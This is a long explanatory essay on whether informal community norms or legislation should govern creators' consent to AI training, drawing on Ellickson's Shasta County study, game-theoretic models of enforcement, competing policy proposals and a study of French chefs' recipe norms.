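# Can community norms rather than statute govern consent to AI training data?

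## Consent to AI training, and how a norm differs from a law

Consent to AI training means that the people who make texts, pictures, music and software agree to the use of their work as training data, the material from which an AI model learns. The companies, laboratories and individuals who develop these models have mostly not asked for consent. Legislatures and courts could decide whether they must. Some creative communities, including French chefs and stand-up comedians, instead restrain copying largely through informal punishment. Whether the makers of training data could do the same depends a good deal on how developers obtain the data.

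### Where training data comes from

Most AI training data comes from the open web. Programs called crawlers collect it by downloading a page, following its links to other pages and repeating the process. Some developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, run their own crawlers. Many have instead started from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly crawls the web and publishes the copies, billions of pages at a time, for anyone to download. Developers then remove duplicates, spam and menus and train on what remains.

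Developers often get web material from other compilers. In 2022 LAION, a German nonprofit, published a list of more than five billion image addresses with captions, extracted from Common Crawl, and the developers of the image generator Stable Diffusion trained it on parts of that list. Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that circulated among AI researchers, came from a pirate library. Developers also license some material. News publishers, picture agencies and the discussion site Reddit have all sold developers access to their archives, though Reddit signed contracts covering posts that its users had written.

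An illustrator's drawing may pass from a portfolio site to Common Crawl, then to someone's list of captioned images, and then to a developer the illustrator has never heard of. Nobody along the way has to contact the illustrator, and the finished model usually shows no obvious trace of the drawing.

### Asking, refusing and naming

Makers who object to AI training on their work want different things. Some want developers to ask first, which is consent in the strict sense. This calls for an opt-in rule, under which nobody may use the work until its maker agrees. Others would settle for an opt-out rule, under which anyone may use the work until its maker objects. Still others mind the anonymity more than the use, and want developers to credit them as a source. A programmer who gives code away may insist only on credit, while a novelist may refuse training on any terms. Makers who want payment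 usually make it a condition of consent.

The choice between opt-in and opt-out matters most for people who do nothing. Their silence counts as refusal under opt-in and as permission under opt-out. With billions of pages involved, most makers will stay silent, many because they do not know the question has arisen. Developers have to find the makers under opt-in, but opt-out makes it the makers' job to find out about the developer.

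In the United States, whether it is legal to train on copyrighted work without permission depends mainly on fair use, the doctrine that allows some unlicensed uses. EU law generally permits text and data mining unless the rightholder opts out through a statement called a rights reservation.

### What makes a rule a norm

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes norms as the informal rules that govern behaviour in groups and societies. A narrower definition suits the question of copying better, in which a norm is a shared rule of conduct that members of a group enforce on one another without courts or the state. Bendor and Swistak (2001), in their game-theoretic study *The Evolution of Norms*, likewise restrict the word to rules backed by sanctions, arguing that a rule is entirely discretionary if breaking it is never punished.

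Several other things restrain copying and are easily confused with norms. A legislature passes a statute, and courts enforce it even against people who never agreed to it or heard of it. Courts also enforce a contract, such as a newspaper's licence to a developer, but it binds only its parties. A technical barrier, such as a login page or a server that refuses requests from a known crawler, works whether or not anyone approves of it, until somebody finds a way round it. A company's voluntary policy is a promise that the company can withdraw. Many developers have said, for example, that their crawlers follow robots.txt, a text file in which a website's operator lists the pages that crawlers may fetch. Such a policy begins to look like a norm only when other people penalise the company for breaking it.

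Community norms can regulate much of what copyright or patents regulate. *Norms-Based Intellectual Property Systems*, Fauchart and von Hippel's study of French chefs, describes systems in which the community's informal consensus replaces a court's finding, and shaming, lost status and refusals to share information replace damages. The norms in such a system determine who may copy what and whom they must credit.

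### Fences in Shasta County

The best-known evidence that people can live by norms while ignoring the statute on the same subject comes from *Of Coase and Cattle* (Ellickson, 1986), a study of landowners in rural Shasta County, northern California. The legal scholar Robert Ellickson interviewed them, mostly in 1982, to test an idea of the economist Ronald Coase. Coase had argued that if bargaining cost nothing, a change in who is liable for straying cattle would not change how people use their land, because neighbours would bargain their way back to the most productive arrangement. Shasta County suited the test because its governing board had switched the liability rule in one area or another dozens of times.

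The liability rule indeed had no effect on the quality of the fences, but this was because neighbours ignored the law, not because they bargained around it. Learning and enforcing legal rules was expensive, a stray cow was a minor problem, and people who expected to live side by side for decades had cheaper ways to settle disputes. Most of them believed that owners are responsible for their animals whatever the legal status of the range. Ellickson asked 25 landowners which liability regime covered their land, and 21 knew, but only a few knew anything about the finer rules that applied there. The lawyers and insurance adjusters he interviewed knew less than the landowners in some respects.

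Boundary fences, which Ellickson discussed in his 1991 book *Order Without Law*, show the gap between norm and statute most clearly. A California statute, Section 841, governs how neighbours divide the cost of a fence, but Fauchart and von Hippel recount that essentially none of the neighbours knew of it. They instead followed a norm that each side paid roughly in proportion to the density of livestock on its land. A rancher with three times as many animals per acre as the neighbour would pay about three quarters of the bill. Nobody stated this as a principle, but Ellickson inferred it from what people did and from how quickly they resolved the hypothetical disputes he put to them. Under another norm, large ranchers never asked the owners of small plots to contribute, although the law would have let them.

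The neighbours enforced these understandings themselves. They dealt with one another over water, controlled burns and the volunteer fire department, and kept a rough mental account of who owed whom. Anyone who fell too far behind could expect gossip first. If that failed, a victim of repeated trespass might drive the offending cattle somewhere inconvenient or threaten to shoot them, and two residents had shot some. Neighbours almost never sued, and in most years the county's courts received no private claims for damage by trespassing livestock.

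Informal enforcement failed against one rancher, Frank Ellis (a pseudonym), who ran large herds across other people's land. Gossip had no effect because he did not care what his neighbours thought. They reported him to the cattlemen's association, thinking a big rancher would at least value the opinion of other big ranchers, but he did not care about that either. His neighbours then petitioned the county to change the liability rule, and lost.

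In a passage from his book that Caplan (1992) quotes in a review, Ellickson attributes the ranchers' indifference to law to the difficulty of learning it. Where information is hard to obtain, he writes, "one cannot assume that people will both know and honor law." Caplan concludes that reforming the law is then of little use, since people will ignore the new version too. This may not fully carry over to training data. In Shasta County neither side knew the law, but a dispute over training data is often between an illustrator who does not know the law and a company whose legal department will notice a change in the statute.

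### When a norm holds

The conditions for enforcement fit into a small inequality, a simplification borrowed from the economics of crime. A group deters copying when

g < p × s

where g is what the copier gains, p is the chance that the group detects the copying and traces it to the copier, and s is what the group's sanction costs the copier. The inequality leaves out conscience. Some people keep to a norm because they think it right, and will do so even when breaking it would pay. It describes what the group can do about everybody else.

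p is high only if someone notices the breach and someone identifies who committed it. In Shasta County, a brand on the cow's flank showed who was responsible. With training data, an artist may notice that images in her style have started to appear but not know which model produced them or how her pictures reached it.

The size of s depends on what the group can withhold. Fauchart and von Hippel argue that a norm is enforceable when the group controls something that the person it targets values. They add that members of very high status often conform less, as do members of very low status who are not committed to staying, because neither needs what the group can give. For Ellis, s was close to zero, so it made no difference that p was close to 1 because his neighbours knew exactly whose cattle were in the hay.

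When s is large, it is usually because people deal with each other repeatedly. Bendor and Swistak use the prisoner's dilemma, a standard model in which two people each choose whether to do the other a favour. In their numerical example, both get 3 if they exchange favours and 1 if neither helps. If one takes a favour without returning it, that person gets 5 and the other gets 0. Cheating therefore gains 2 at once. If the victim refuses all favours from then on, the cheat gets 1 instead of 3 in every later round, a loss of 2 each time. Let d be the chance that the pair will meet for another round. The expected loss is 2d + 2d² + 2d³ + …, or 2d/(1 − d), which exceeds the gain of 2 when d is above one half. In the terms of the inequality, g is 2, p is 1 because the victim always knows, and s grows with d.

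That calculation covers two people. In a group, outsiders to a quarrel must also punish the cheat, and Bendor and Swistak's central result explains why. Suppose A cheats B while C gets on well with both. C would lose a profitable relationship by punishing A, so C would rather leave the punishing to others. People who don't punish then do better than people who do, newcomers imitate them, and the group gradually stops punishing. Bendor and Swistak prove that, when the future matters enough, no fixed rule of punishing only wrongs to oneself is stable under every process by which people might revise their behaviour. Under one rule that is stable, everyone starts as a friend, and anyone who cheats a friend or keeps cooperating with a foe becomes a foe. C must then shun A or lose the cooperation of B and everyone else. With the payoffs above and a long enough future, the rule withstands deviants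 as long as they make up less than about a third of the group.

The group must also agree on what counts as a breach, or its members will punish different things. In *There's No Free Laugh (Anymore)*, a study of stand-up comedians, Oliar and Sprigman (2008) suggest that effective enforcement out of court requires ownership to be clear to the community, which they say explains why comedians' ownership rules are so crude. Makers who disagree about whether training is a form of copying, or whether credit would make it acceptable, will find it hard to agree on a similarly crude rule.

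As a hypothetical example of these conditions, suppose forty illustrators sell work to a small games studio, and losing any one of them would cost the studio $2,000. The studio would save $10,000 by training an image model on their portfolios without asking. Suppose also that there is a one-in-four chance that the illustrators find out and trace the model to the studio.

- If only one illustrator then refuses to work for the studio, the expected cost is 0.25 × $2,000, or $500, and copying pays.
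- If all forty refuse, it is 0.25 × $80,000, or $20,000, and copying does not pay.
- If twenty refuse, the expected cost equals the gain, and the studio has no reason either way.
- If the studio buys a ready-made dataset and the chance of discovery falls to one in twenty, even a boycott by all forty costs it only $4,000 in expectation, and copying pays again.

The example does not cover a developer that buys nothing from illustrators. For such a developer, s is zero unless someone it depends on sides with the illustrators.

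A norm can hold without being a good one. Bendor and Swistak show that punishment by third parties can sustain a wasteful rule as well as a useful one, although more cooperative rules withstand more deviants. A community's success in enforcing a ban on training would therefore not show that the ban served its members or the public.

### Groups of strangers

Ellickson's neighbours formed a close-knit group whose members dealt with each other repeatedly, learned of each other's conduct and could punish it. The makers of training data are scattered over the world, and most will never deal with an AI developer. In *Social Norms as a Substitute for Law*, Druzin proposes judging how far norms can replace regulation by the intensity of repeated interaction between the same parties. An illustrator and a distant AI company have almost no such interaction, so by that measure norms could hardly replace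 regulation between them.

Bendor and Swistak's model is less discouraging because the flow of information matters more in it than how often any two people meet. If A cheats B and never sees B again, the norm can still hold, as long as the people A meets next have heard about it and expect to be around long enough for punishment to have an effect. The news can arrive late, but the norm fails if it never arrives, because people can't punish a breach they never learn of. Bendor and Swistak also suspect, but have not proved, that informal enforcement becomes more fragile as communities get larger and monitoring gets harder.

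The legal scholar Lior Strahilevitz calls the groups in between "intermediate-knit". In such a group, strangers deal with strangers, but each does so in front of people they know and expect to meet again. News spreads easily among these companions but poorly between strangers. The wronged stranger may have no hold over the offender, and the sanction comes from the companions who were watching. Oliar and Sprigman place the several thousand stand-up comedians in the United States in this class. For an AI developer, the companions would be its employees, its customers and other developers. They can sanction the developer only if they learn what it trained on and think the makers of that material had a right to object.

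## The four main views

People disagree about what AI developers owe the makers of training data and who could enforce those obligations. Four positions cover most of the debate. The first group thinks community norms can govern consent without new law, and the second wants a statute. The third wants communities and standards bodies to write the terms and the law to make them binding. The fourth denies that developers need anyone's consent to train AI on published work. The groups overlap, and Creative Commons, the nonprofit that publishes standard licences for sharing work freely, has moved from the first towards the third since 2025.

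### Norms can do the work

The case for norms comes from trades in which copyright is of little use. Copyright barely covers a recipe or the premise of a joke, and few comedians could afford to sue over one. Fauchart and von Hippel found that chefs restrain copying anyway, and Oliar and Sprigman found the same of comedians. Supporters of norms argue from such cases that the members of a trade know which kinds of copying hurt it, so their rules fit it better than a statute that has to cover software, films and wallpaper alike. They also argue that gossip and snubs cost less than lawyers, that a community can change its rules without waiting for a legislature, and that it can protect things a statute leaves out, such as a chef's claim to credit for a dish.

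Oliar and Sprigman add a reason to keep legislators away, which is that a stronger copyright law might crowd out comedians' norms. If suing became easier, for instance, comedians might stop shaming thieves, and those who still could not afford to sue would lose the protection they had. Henry Smith, who summarises the argument in *Does Equity Pass the Laugh Test?*, concedes that the comedians' system is extremely simple and carries a danger of mob justice. But it does protect the effort that goes into new material, and probably does so better than a stronger copyright law would. Oliar and Sprigman call themselves "cautiously optimistic" about stand-up only, and leave the final assessment to further work.

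Slater and Masiello (2023), two technology policy consultants, apply the argument to AI in *Beyond Copyright*. They begin with complaints that copyright doesn't explain. Adobe trained its image generator on pictures it was licensed to use, but some of their creators objected because they had not foreseen this use when they agreed to the licence. Fan fiction writers, who borrow other people's characters without permission, also object to training on their stories. Slater and Masiello conclude that many creators feel a developer has broken an implicit social contract, whether or not it has broken the law.

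They argue that someone has to decide which uses require consent, since nobody needs an author's consent to read a book or parody it. They think a new legal right over training would get in the way of other creators who rely on AI tools, and that norms and technical standards could draw finer distinctions and adapt as uses change. Their main precedent is robots.txt, which commercial search engines broadly obeyed although no law explicitly required it. They also give some early examples from AI. OpenAI had explained how a website could block its training crawler, and Stability AI had taken account of refusals collected by Spawning, a company that builds opt-out tools. The crowdfunding site Kickstarter planned to ask people raising money for AI tools how they handled consent, so that backers could consider the answer.

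Most of these are only voluntary policies, but Kickstarter's comes close to a norm, because backers who dislike a project's answer can decline to fund it. Slater, a former director of information policy at Google, and Masiello admit that such tools involve trade-offs and won't satisfy everyone. In their view, norms need to settle only who may use what and for which purposes, which is less than their critics tend to assume. They would deal with lost income mainly through labour agreements, taxation and a better safety net. They point to the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, in which the writers' union bargained over who gains from AI more than over whether studios may use it.

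The most developed proposal of this kind was CC signals. *Introducing CC Signals* (Creative Commons, 2025) described a small set of standard requests that dataset holders could attach to their data, in a form both people and machines could read. Holders could ask developers to give back through credit, financial support or contributions in kind. The signals were not meant to restrict training. A collection with many authors would have one "declaring party", responsible for working out with its community which signal to choose.

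Creative Commons reasoned that developers would ignore thousands of makers who each set different terms. If libraries, archives and publishers all asked for the same few things, they would be harder to ignore, and refusing would look like bad behaviour towards a whole community. The signals might be legally binding in some cases and would otherwise depend on what Creative Commons called their ethical weight.

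Ten months later, Creative Commons gave up on this reasoning. In its *Update on CC Signals* (2026), it reported that the people it consulted had said directly and consistently that preference signals "without enforcement do not meaningfully shift power". It now describes CC signals as a framework of legal tools and guiding norms. The first tool will be a standard contract, and in *Advancing CC Signals*, Harris (2026) expects a public alpha version in early 2027. Creative Commons had originally planned an alpha launch for November 2025.

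Creative Commons had called social norms arguably the most important part of human governance, so its change of mind is striking. But it is weaker evidence against norms than it looks, because the organisation was responding to what people said in consultations and had not yet released a version that developers could honour or ignore.

### Makers need a statute

The legal scholars Frank Pasquale and Haochen Sun think voluntary arrangements will fail. "Self-regulation will not be effective here," they write in *Consent and Compensation* (2024), which sets out a replacement. They base their case on how much developers gain from other people's work and how little any single maker can do about it.

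They argue first that generative AI harms the people whose work it is trained on. A search engine also copies pages on a huge scale, but it sends readers to them. A generative model offers a substitute for the original, usually without citing the works its output most resembles. It therefore competes with the people who made those works, and its developer has a strong motive to keep taking their work without paying. Pasquale and Sun say that many developers ignored robots.txt, and that companies including Meta and Bloomberg trained models on the pirated books in Books3.

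Makers then struggle to respond. Developers' secrecy makes it hard for them to trace their work to a model, and those who manage it face high legal costs. Taking one copyright case through the US federal courts, from pretrial to appeal, costs an average of $278,000. Large organizations fare much better than individuals. When the *New York Times* threatened to sue OpenAI, Common Crawl removed the newspaper's material from its datasets. The German photographer Robert Kneschke asked LAION to remove his pictures from its dataset. According to *A Principle of Artistic Data Sovereignty* (Jenkins, 2025), LAION replied that it had nothing to delete and demanded €887 from him for making an unjustified claim. Kneschke then sued and lost.

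Pasquale and Sun argue that developers' own opt-out forms don't close the gap, and quote artists calling them "a bad joke" and a publicity stunt. They also argue that developers need protection from themselves, because if unpaid makers give up, models will increasingly learn from the output of earlier models. Researchers have found that repeated training of this kind makes a model reflect the original data less accurately, an effect they call model collapse. This part of the argument has held up less well than the rest because models have improved a great deal since 2024, though the prediction concerns a longer period than two years.

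Their remedy has two parts, and neither is opt-in. The first is an opt-out that depends on proof of copying:

- A copyright owner finds that a model has produced a copy of a work, or something substantially similar, and sends the developer a notice with evidence of the copying and of ownership.
- The developer must then stop the model from doing it again. It may remove the work from its dataset, filter the model's output, or use "machine unlearning", which tries to take the influence of a particular work out of a trained model.
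- A developer that disagrees can send back its reasons, including a claim of fair use. One that simply fails to reply pays a penalty.
- Because retraining is expensive, owners would file objections by an annual deadline, so that a developer never has to retrain more than once a year on their account.

This scheme gives no right of refusal to a novelist whose book a model has learned from but never reproduces. Pasquale and Sun explicitly set this limit because they want to leave fair use intact. The opt-out therefore gives much less than many writers are asking for.

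The second part is a levy on developers, paid out to owners who have neither opted out nor sold a licence. It addresses the problem of silence, since someone who never hears of the opt-out can still receive money. Critics object that dividing the money among so many people would leave each with almost nothing. Pasquale and Sun reply that a single payment of $5 million for the nearly 200,000 books in Books3 would come to at least $25 a book. A payment of $50 million, which they put at less than a thousandth of Microsoft's net income in 2023, would come to $250 a book. A levy of 5% on a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue would raise $500 million a year. They cite a 1992 US law that put a 2% charge on certain digital audio recorders to benefit musicians and publishers. Small and nonprofit developers might pay little or nothing, and a developer that had licensed all its data would be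 exempt.

Pasquale and Sun doubt that owners would withdraw in large enough numbers to leave the models short of data, because people rarely use opt-outs. Hardly anyone tells a bank to stop sharing their information, although most people dislike the practice. They also cite researchers who matched the quality of the image generator Stable Diffusion 2 with about 3% of the data, roughly 70 million images, and found about as many images available under Creative Commons licences. Nor do they consider slower AI development an obvious harm.

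Authors' organisations go further than Pasquale and Sun. More than 15,000 writers, including Margaret Atwood and Dan Brown, endorsed an Authors Guild open letter asking developers for consent, credit and fair pay. In the Guild's 2023 survey, 90% of writers thought authors should be paid when their books are used to train AI. In July 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal took up the demand for prior consent in a bill that would let people sue companies that use their copyrighted work or personal data for AI without express permission. Others have sought consent without legislation. Ed Newton-Rex, who resigned from an AI company over its position on unlicensed music, set up a certificate for models that use no copyrighted work without a licence. The certificate has force only if customers care about it, so it is an attempt to build a norm.

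The legal scholar Jennifer Rothman objects to norms for a different reason, which would apply even if a community could enforce them perfectly. In her work on custom in intellectual property, she argues that customs tend to reflect the interests of those with the most power in a trade. A film producer, for instance, may pay for a licence that the law doesn't require, because a lawsuit would cost more than the fee. If other producers do the same, a court may eventually take the practice as proof that everyone accepts a duty to pay, even though nobody consulted the people who disagreed or those who dropped their projects because they couldn't afford the fee.

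Rothman (2009) applied this to comedy in *Custom, Comedy and the Value of Dissent*, a reply to Oliar and Sprigman. She accepts that norms govern the daily life of comedians more than copyright does, but concludes that judges and legislators owe those norms no deference. She also suggests ways in which comedians and courts could disrupt the more restrictive ones. She worries that people use custom to extend intellectual property beyond its legal limits, so her argument does not naturally support those who want a stronger statute. For training data, it seems to count against customs that favour developers as well as those that favour publishers. If a court asked what is customary on the web, it might find whatever the largest developers had got used to doing, or a refusal that a few well-organised publishers had made on behalf of everyone else.

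### Communities write the terms and law makes them binding

Much of the disagreement between the first two groups disappears if different people write the rules and enforce them. Makers and the institutions that look after collections know what they object to, and legislators do not. An archive may welcome researchers but resent a company that downloads everything and gives nothing back, while a novelist may want no machine use of any kind. But companies can ignore these wishes if they can do so without consequence. So the law should impose a general duty to respect them and let communities and technical bodies work out how to express them.

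The EU's opt-out has roughly this structure. The law gives effect to a rights reservation but leaves much of how to write one to practice. Paul Keller of Open Future, a European think tank on the digital commons, has defended the arrangement, provided that makers get a standard opt-out that every developer can read. He co-wrote a draft vocabulary for such preferences for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that sets basic internet standards. A shared vocabulary matters to both sides, because a developer can plausibly claim not to have understood a refusal if every website words its refusal differently.

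Creative Commons now makes a similar argument in *From Signals to Infrastructure* (2026), where it complains that defences against AI developers also keep out everyone else. The scholarly society ACM recommends a licence that forbids adaptations, which hinders human collaboration. News publishers block crawlers, including those that build archives. X put its data behind a paywall and shut out researchers. Creative Commons therefore wants narrower opt-outs that would stop commercial training while still allowing preservation, nonprofit research and education, and it has proposed additions to the IETF vocabulary for this purpose. It would also require credit, which was one of the requests a holder could make under the first version of CC signals.

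Its new contract follows the same plan on a smaller scale. Harris describes it as a standard agreement for organisations that offer bulk access to a collection, through a download or a direct connection for software. The Wikimedia Foundation, Cambridge University Press and the Munch Museum were among those who worked on the draft at a meeting in Chicago in November 2026. Suppose a museum has put two million photographs online. At present it can let every crawler in, or block them all and lose the students and archivists along with the AI companies. With the contract, it could keep the pages open to visitors and offer the whole collection as a single download. A commercial developer would have to credit the museum and help with its server costs, while a university would get the same files without those conditions.

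A developer that crawls the museum's public pages, or finds copies of them in Common Crawl, has not signed the contract and is not bound by it. For a large and well-kept collection, a clean, complete download may be worth more to a developer than a scrape. An individual illustrator with sixty drawings on a portfolio site has no such advantage and would depend on the general duty in the statute.

Jenkins doubts that a right to opt out does much for individuals, even in Europe. It should strengthen rightholders' bargaining position, she writes, but it also entrenches the imbalance of power between creators and the dominant AI companies. She would let developers train but require them by law to pay. Because a model draws on a vast body of work and no one can price a single picture's contribution, she would assess what developers owe at the level of the creative community instead of asking each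 artist to prove a claim. She calls the material "artistic data" and bases her scheme on data trusts, in which trustees manage data on behalf of many people. Like Pasquale and Sun, she proposes a levy, and like Creative Commons, she emphasizes communities, but her scheme gives up individual consent almost entirely.

A further argument for legal backing concerns people who belong to neither side. Writing for the advocacy group Public Knowledge and for Creative Commons, Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026) describe two kinds of enclosure in *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*. Developers lock up information through exclusive deals and by taking it against its owners' wishes, and publishers respond with blocks, licences and lawsuits. Large companies on both sides can cope because they can afford to pay one another. Researchers, small developers and ordinary readers can't afford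 to pay, and nobody negotiates for them. Macpherson and Tumadóttir therefore want policymakers to push both sides towards a better arrangement, and to compel them where necessary.

### Developers owe no consent

The fourth group thinks the other three wrongly assume that the maker of a published work is entitled to control learning from it. Copyright gives an author control over a particular expression but leaves facts, ideas and styles free for anyone to use, and this group thinks a model mostly takes these from a text. Training involves making copies, but nobody reads them for pleasure or buys them in place of the book. The legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey argue in *Fair Learning*, which Pasquale and Sun quote against their own position, that a machine-learning system often makes a "transformative" use of a work for the purposes of fair use, because the copy serves a new purpose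 even though the work itself is unchanged.

Defenders of this view can answer the two most obvious complaints. If a model reproduces a protected passage, the author can sue over that passage, and a court can judge the output separately from the training. If a model produces a new romance novel that competes with the ones it learned from, defenders see no wrong, because human novelists also learn from books they later compete with, and copyright has never protected authors against rivals who write something different.

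US courts have not settled whether AI training is fair use. *Keeping the Internet Human* (Hollich, 2026) reports that training was fair use in *Bartz v. Anthropic* but not in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*. It also lists an Indian case in which training counted as fair dealing, a similar doctrine, and a German case in which OpenAI infringed copyright by storing song lyrics in its model and reproducing them.

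Another argument concerns who would gain from a duty to ask. In 2025 Creative Commons itself warned that expanding copyright to control training could stifle innovation and access to knowledge, and that material which becomes risky to use ends up with the wealthy. Mantegna (2024) argues in *ARTificial* that most illustrators cannot enforce their copyrights as a wealthy studio can, so the usual intermediaries may capture whatever developers pay. Lawsuits over training also revive old arguments against linking and web scraping, on which much of the internet depends. A right to payment for artists who contribute to a model would do nothing for the workers who label its data, often for very little money.

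Mantegna belongs only partly in this group. She accepts that makers have a grievance, since she calls the appropriation of artists' work unethical and thinks their labour deserves pay, but she wants the pay to come by some other route, which might be taxation, culture funds or a universal basic income. Even if the fair-use argument succeeds completely, it shows only that the state should not force developers to ask permission. A community can still regard a lawful act as shabby and shun people for it. Slater and Masiello find the case for fair use compelling but would still like developers to respect makers' wishes.

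To object to norms as well, the fourth group needs to show that informal refusal does harm of its own. Fauchart and von Hippel supply a starting point, although they are sympathetic to norms. Economists and lawyers often treat material that no one legally owns as an information commons, which anybody may use. Fauchart and von Hippel point out that if communities have their own property rules, many such commons may turn out to be "criss-crossed by norms-based fences", with community members deciding who gets in. For example, anyone may legally use a recipe, but chefs who use a colleague's may damage their reputation.

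These norms can be more restrictive than copyright. Unlike copyright, the comedians' norms protect ideas as well as wording, have no expiry date, and make no fair use exception for critics and parodists. A norm against training, which no court could strike down, could similarly cover a dead author's letters, a government report or a list of chemical measurements if enough people came to feel that AI should not be trained on them.

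The open-access movement has split over this. Creative Commons reports that some of its members see any tool for controlling AI uses that copyright doesn't cover as a betrayal, while others think such tools are essential. Its practical advice still leans towards openness. Hollich recommends the most permissive licence that meets a maker's goals, because a restrictive one may hinder human readers and do little to stop AI developers. If she is right about developers, makers who choose restrictive licences may be hindering human readers for very little protection in return. Whether she is right is an empirical question about how developers behave.

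### Where the facts could decide

Some of this disagreement is about values, and no study will tell a novelist whether a machine that learns from her book has wronged her. But each position also relies on claims about how people and companies behave:

- Can a community punish its own members for copying? Supporters of norms need at least this much, and French chefs provide the most closely studied case.
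- Do norms bind outsiders? If they stop at the edge of the trade, they will not restrain AI companies, which is what Pasquale and Sun expect. Stand-up comedy offers a test.
- What happens to makers where copying is allowed? Pasquale and Sun fear that people will stop creating, and the fashion industry has lived with a good deal of lawful copying.
- Can a community agree on terms for training on its own work? Anyone who wants communities to write the rules has to assume so. Fan fiction writers have strong norms about borrowing and an unusual legal position.
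- Can robots.txt and its successors express what makers want? A signal that cannot tell a search engine from a training run, or a university from a company, would bring back the blunt choice that Creative Commons complains about.
- Do AI developers obey the signals? Slater and Masiello's proposal depends on this more than on anything else.
- Whose decision does a signal express? A website's operator may refuse or permit training without asking the people who wrote the pages, and Rothman's concern about dissenters applies to them.
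- Can developers credit the sources of training data? Many makers would settle for credit, but Harris accepts that with current language models nobody can generally trace a particular answer to a particular source.
- Do norms need law behind them? Creative Commons has concluded that they do, while Oliar and Sprigman worry that stronger law would weaken them.

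## Can a community punish those who copy? Evidence from chefs

The law gives little help to a chef who wants to stop a colleague copying a dish. In the United States, copyright does not protect a list of ingredients or a simple set of directions, as the U.S. Copyright Office explains in *Works Not Protected by Copyright*. A cookbook writer can register the photographs and an imaginative explanation of a recipe, but the registration does not cover the ingredients, the method or the dish itself. For example, the Office would refuse to register a recipe for Caesar dressing with eleven ingredients and three short steps. In a 1996 case about cookbooks that had copied recipes from a Dannon yogurt cookbook, a federal appeals court held that copyright protected the way the recipes were compiled and presented, but not their content, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press in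 *Recipe in copyrighted collection lacks individual protection* (1996).

Patents are rarely available either, because an invention must be new and not obvious to others in the trade. *Patenting Recipes*, by the law firm Norris McLaughlin, quotes a 1949 ruling that adding or leaving out common ingredients is not an invention merely because nobody had done it before. Some recipes do get patents, but the US Patent Office, quoted in the National Law Review, says they are more likely to come from a laboratory than a kitchen counter. Trade secret law can cover a hidden technique, and chefs sometimes warn a former employee's new restaurant in writing not to use what the employee learned. But the chefs Fauchart and von Hippel interviewed could not recall anyone going to court over it, and thought a lawsuit would be too difficult and expensive.

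French law has a similar gap. The law firm Dreyfus called it "speechless" on culinary creations in *Towards the protection of culinary creations by certificate* (2019). Brenier, Perrut and colleagues proposed a bill to the National Assembly to fill the gap, the *Proposition de loi relative à la protection des recettes et créations culinaires* (2019). Dreyfus reports that the bill would have set up a public institute to protect certified dishes.

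### Three rules of the kitchen

Fauchart and von Hippel, who study innovation, chose French haute cuisine because recipes are valuable there and the law barely protects them. The Michelin guide expects its starred restaurants to keep inventing dishes, and losing a star can cut a restaurant's sales by as much as half. They interviewed ten chefs with restaurants near Paris, seven of whom held stars, and all ten described the same three norms:

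- A chef must not copy a colleague's recipe exactly. Creative variations are fine. Nobody could say precisely how different a variation must be, but chefs think they know a copy when they see one.
- A chef who learns something from a colleague in confidence must not pass it on without permission. The colleague doesn't usually state this condition, because both take it for granted.
- A chef must credit the author of a significant recipe, even if the author has already published it in a cookbook or shown it on television.

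The ban on exact copying applies even when everything needed to make the dish is public. Chefs therefore don't accept the argument that a colleague who publishes a recipe has given it away. Many AI developers make roughly the same argument about material on the open web.

One interviewee gave the researchers a letter that a famous chef had written to a former employee. The employee had presented the chef's recipes on television without naming him, which the chef called "an unacceptable indelicacy". He sent copies of the letter to several colleagues. The copies mattered more than the rebuke, because colleagues who hadn't seen the programme learned of the offence and could treat the offender accordingly.

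A 2006 case shows how fast such news can travel. An Australian chef working in New York noticed that dishes on the website of Interlude, a Melbourne restaurant, looked identical to those of well-known American restaurants. He posted links to photographs of both on eGullet, an online forum for chefs and food enthusiasts. Interlude's chef, Robin Wickens, took his pictures down and replied that he had picked up ideas as an intern at Alinea in Chicago, and that people naturally imitate and develop what they see. Most who answered condemned him, some with obvious enjoyment. The forum's managers closed the discussion after five days, but newspapers had already picked up the story, and Wickens wrote to two American chefs to apologize for not crediting them. Alinea's co-owner agreed that Wickens had broken no intellectual property law.

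### Testing whether chefs enforce the rules

Chefs might describe a code of honour to a visitor but ignore it at work, so Fauchart and von Hippel checked by mailing a questionnaire to 485 chefs in France recognised by the Michelin guide. They received 104 responses, of which 94 were usable. Of these, 62% came from one-star chefs and 28% from chefs with Michelin "forks", a lesser distinction. None came from a three-star chef, which leaves a gap in the evidence because, in theory, people of very high status should care least about a group's disapproval.

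Each chef described the last time they gave a colleague information about a recipe and the last time they refused. They then answered the same questions about both colleagues, including how likely each was to respect the three norms. Comparing two answers from the same chef removes some obvious sources of error, such as some chefs' tendency to distrust everybody.

Chefs expected better behaviour from the colleagues they had helped than from those they had turned away:

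| What the chef expected of the colleague | Chefs in the comparison | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Will not copy my recipe exactly | 61 | below 0.0035 |
| Will credit me as its author | 72 | below 0.014 |
| Will ask before passing the information on | 65 | below 0.063 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if chefs' expectations were the same for both colleagues. Researchers usually want it below 0.05, so the result for passing on information doesn't meet that threshold, although Fauchart and von Hippel count it as significant. Their tests were also one-tailed, so they looked only for a difference in the direction they had predicted. A two-tailed test would roughly double the p-values, but those for copying and credit would still be below 0.05. They don't report the size of the differences, but they say the link was strongest when the information was valuable.

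The researchers raise several doubts about their own finding. A chef who has refused someone may decide afterwards that the person must have been untrustworthy. To reduce this risk, the researchers left their interest in norms out of the covering letter and scattered the relevant questions among others. The survey also measured only what chefs expected, and nobody checked whether the colleagues they refused had ever copied anything.

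Self-protection is a more serious rival explanation. A chef who expects a colleague to steal a recipe has good reason to keep it from him even if no norm exists. Fauchart and von Hippel answer that the motive hardly matters because the refusal enforces the norm either way. They are right about the effect on the person refused, but a norm needs people to punish wrongs done to others, and a chef who refuses only likely thieves is protecting his own recipes. The circulated letter and the eGullet affair are better evidence that people other than the victim join in the punishment, though they are only two cases.

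### Why being refused hurts

Refusal works as a punishment because chefs regularly need information from one another that they can't get from a menu. About three quarters of the respondents said that at least a quarter of their recipes would be hard for another chef to reproduce without help. In the previous year, 90% of respondents had received at least one request for information about a recipe, and 28% had received six or more.

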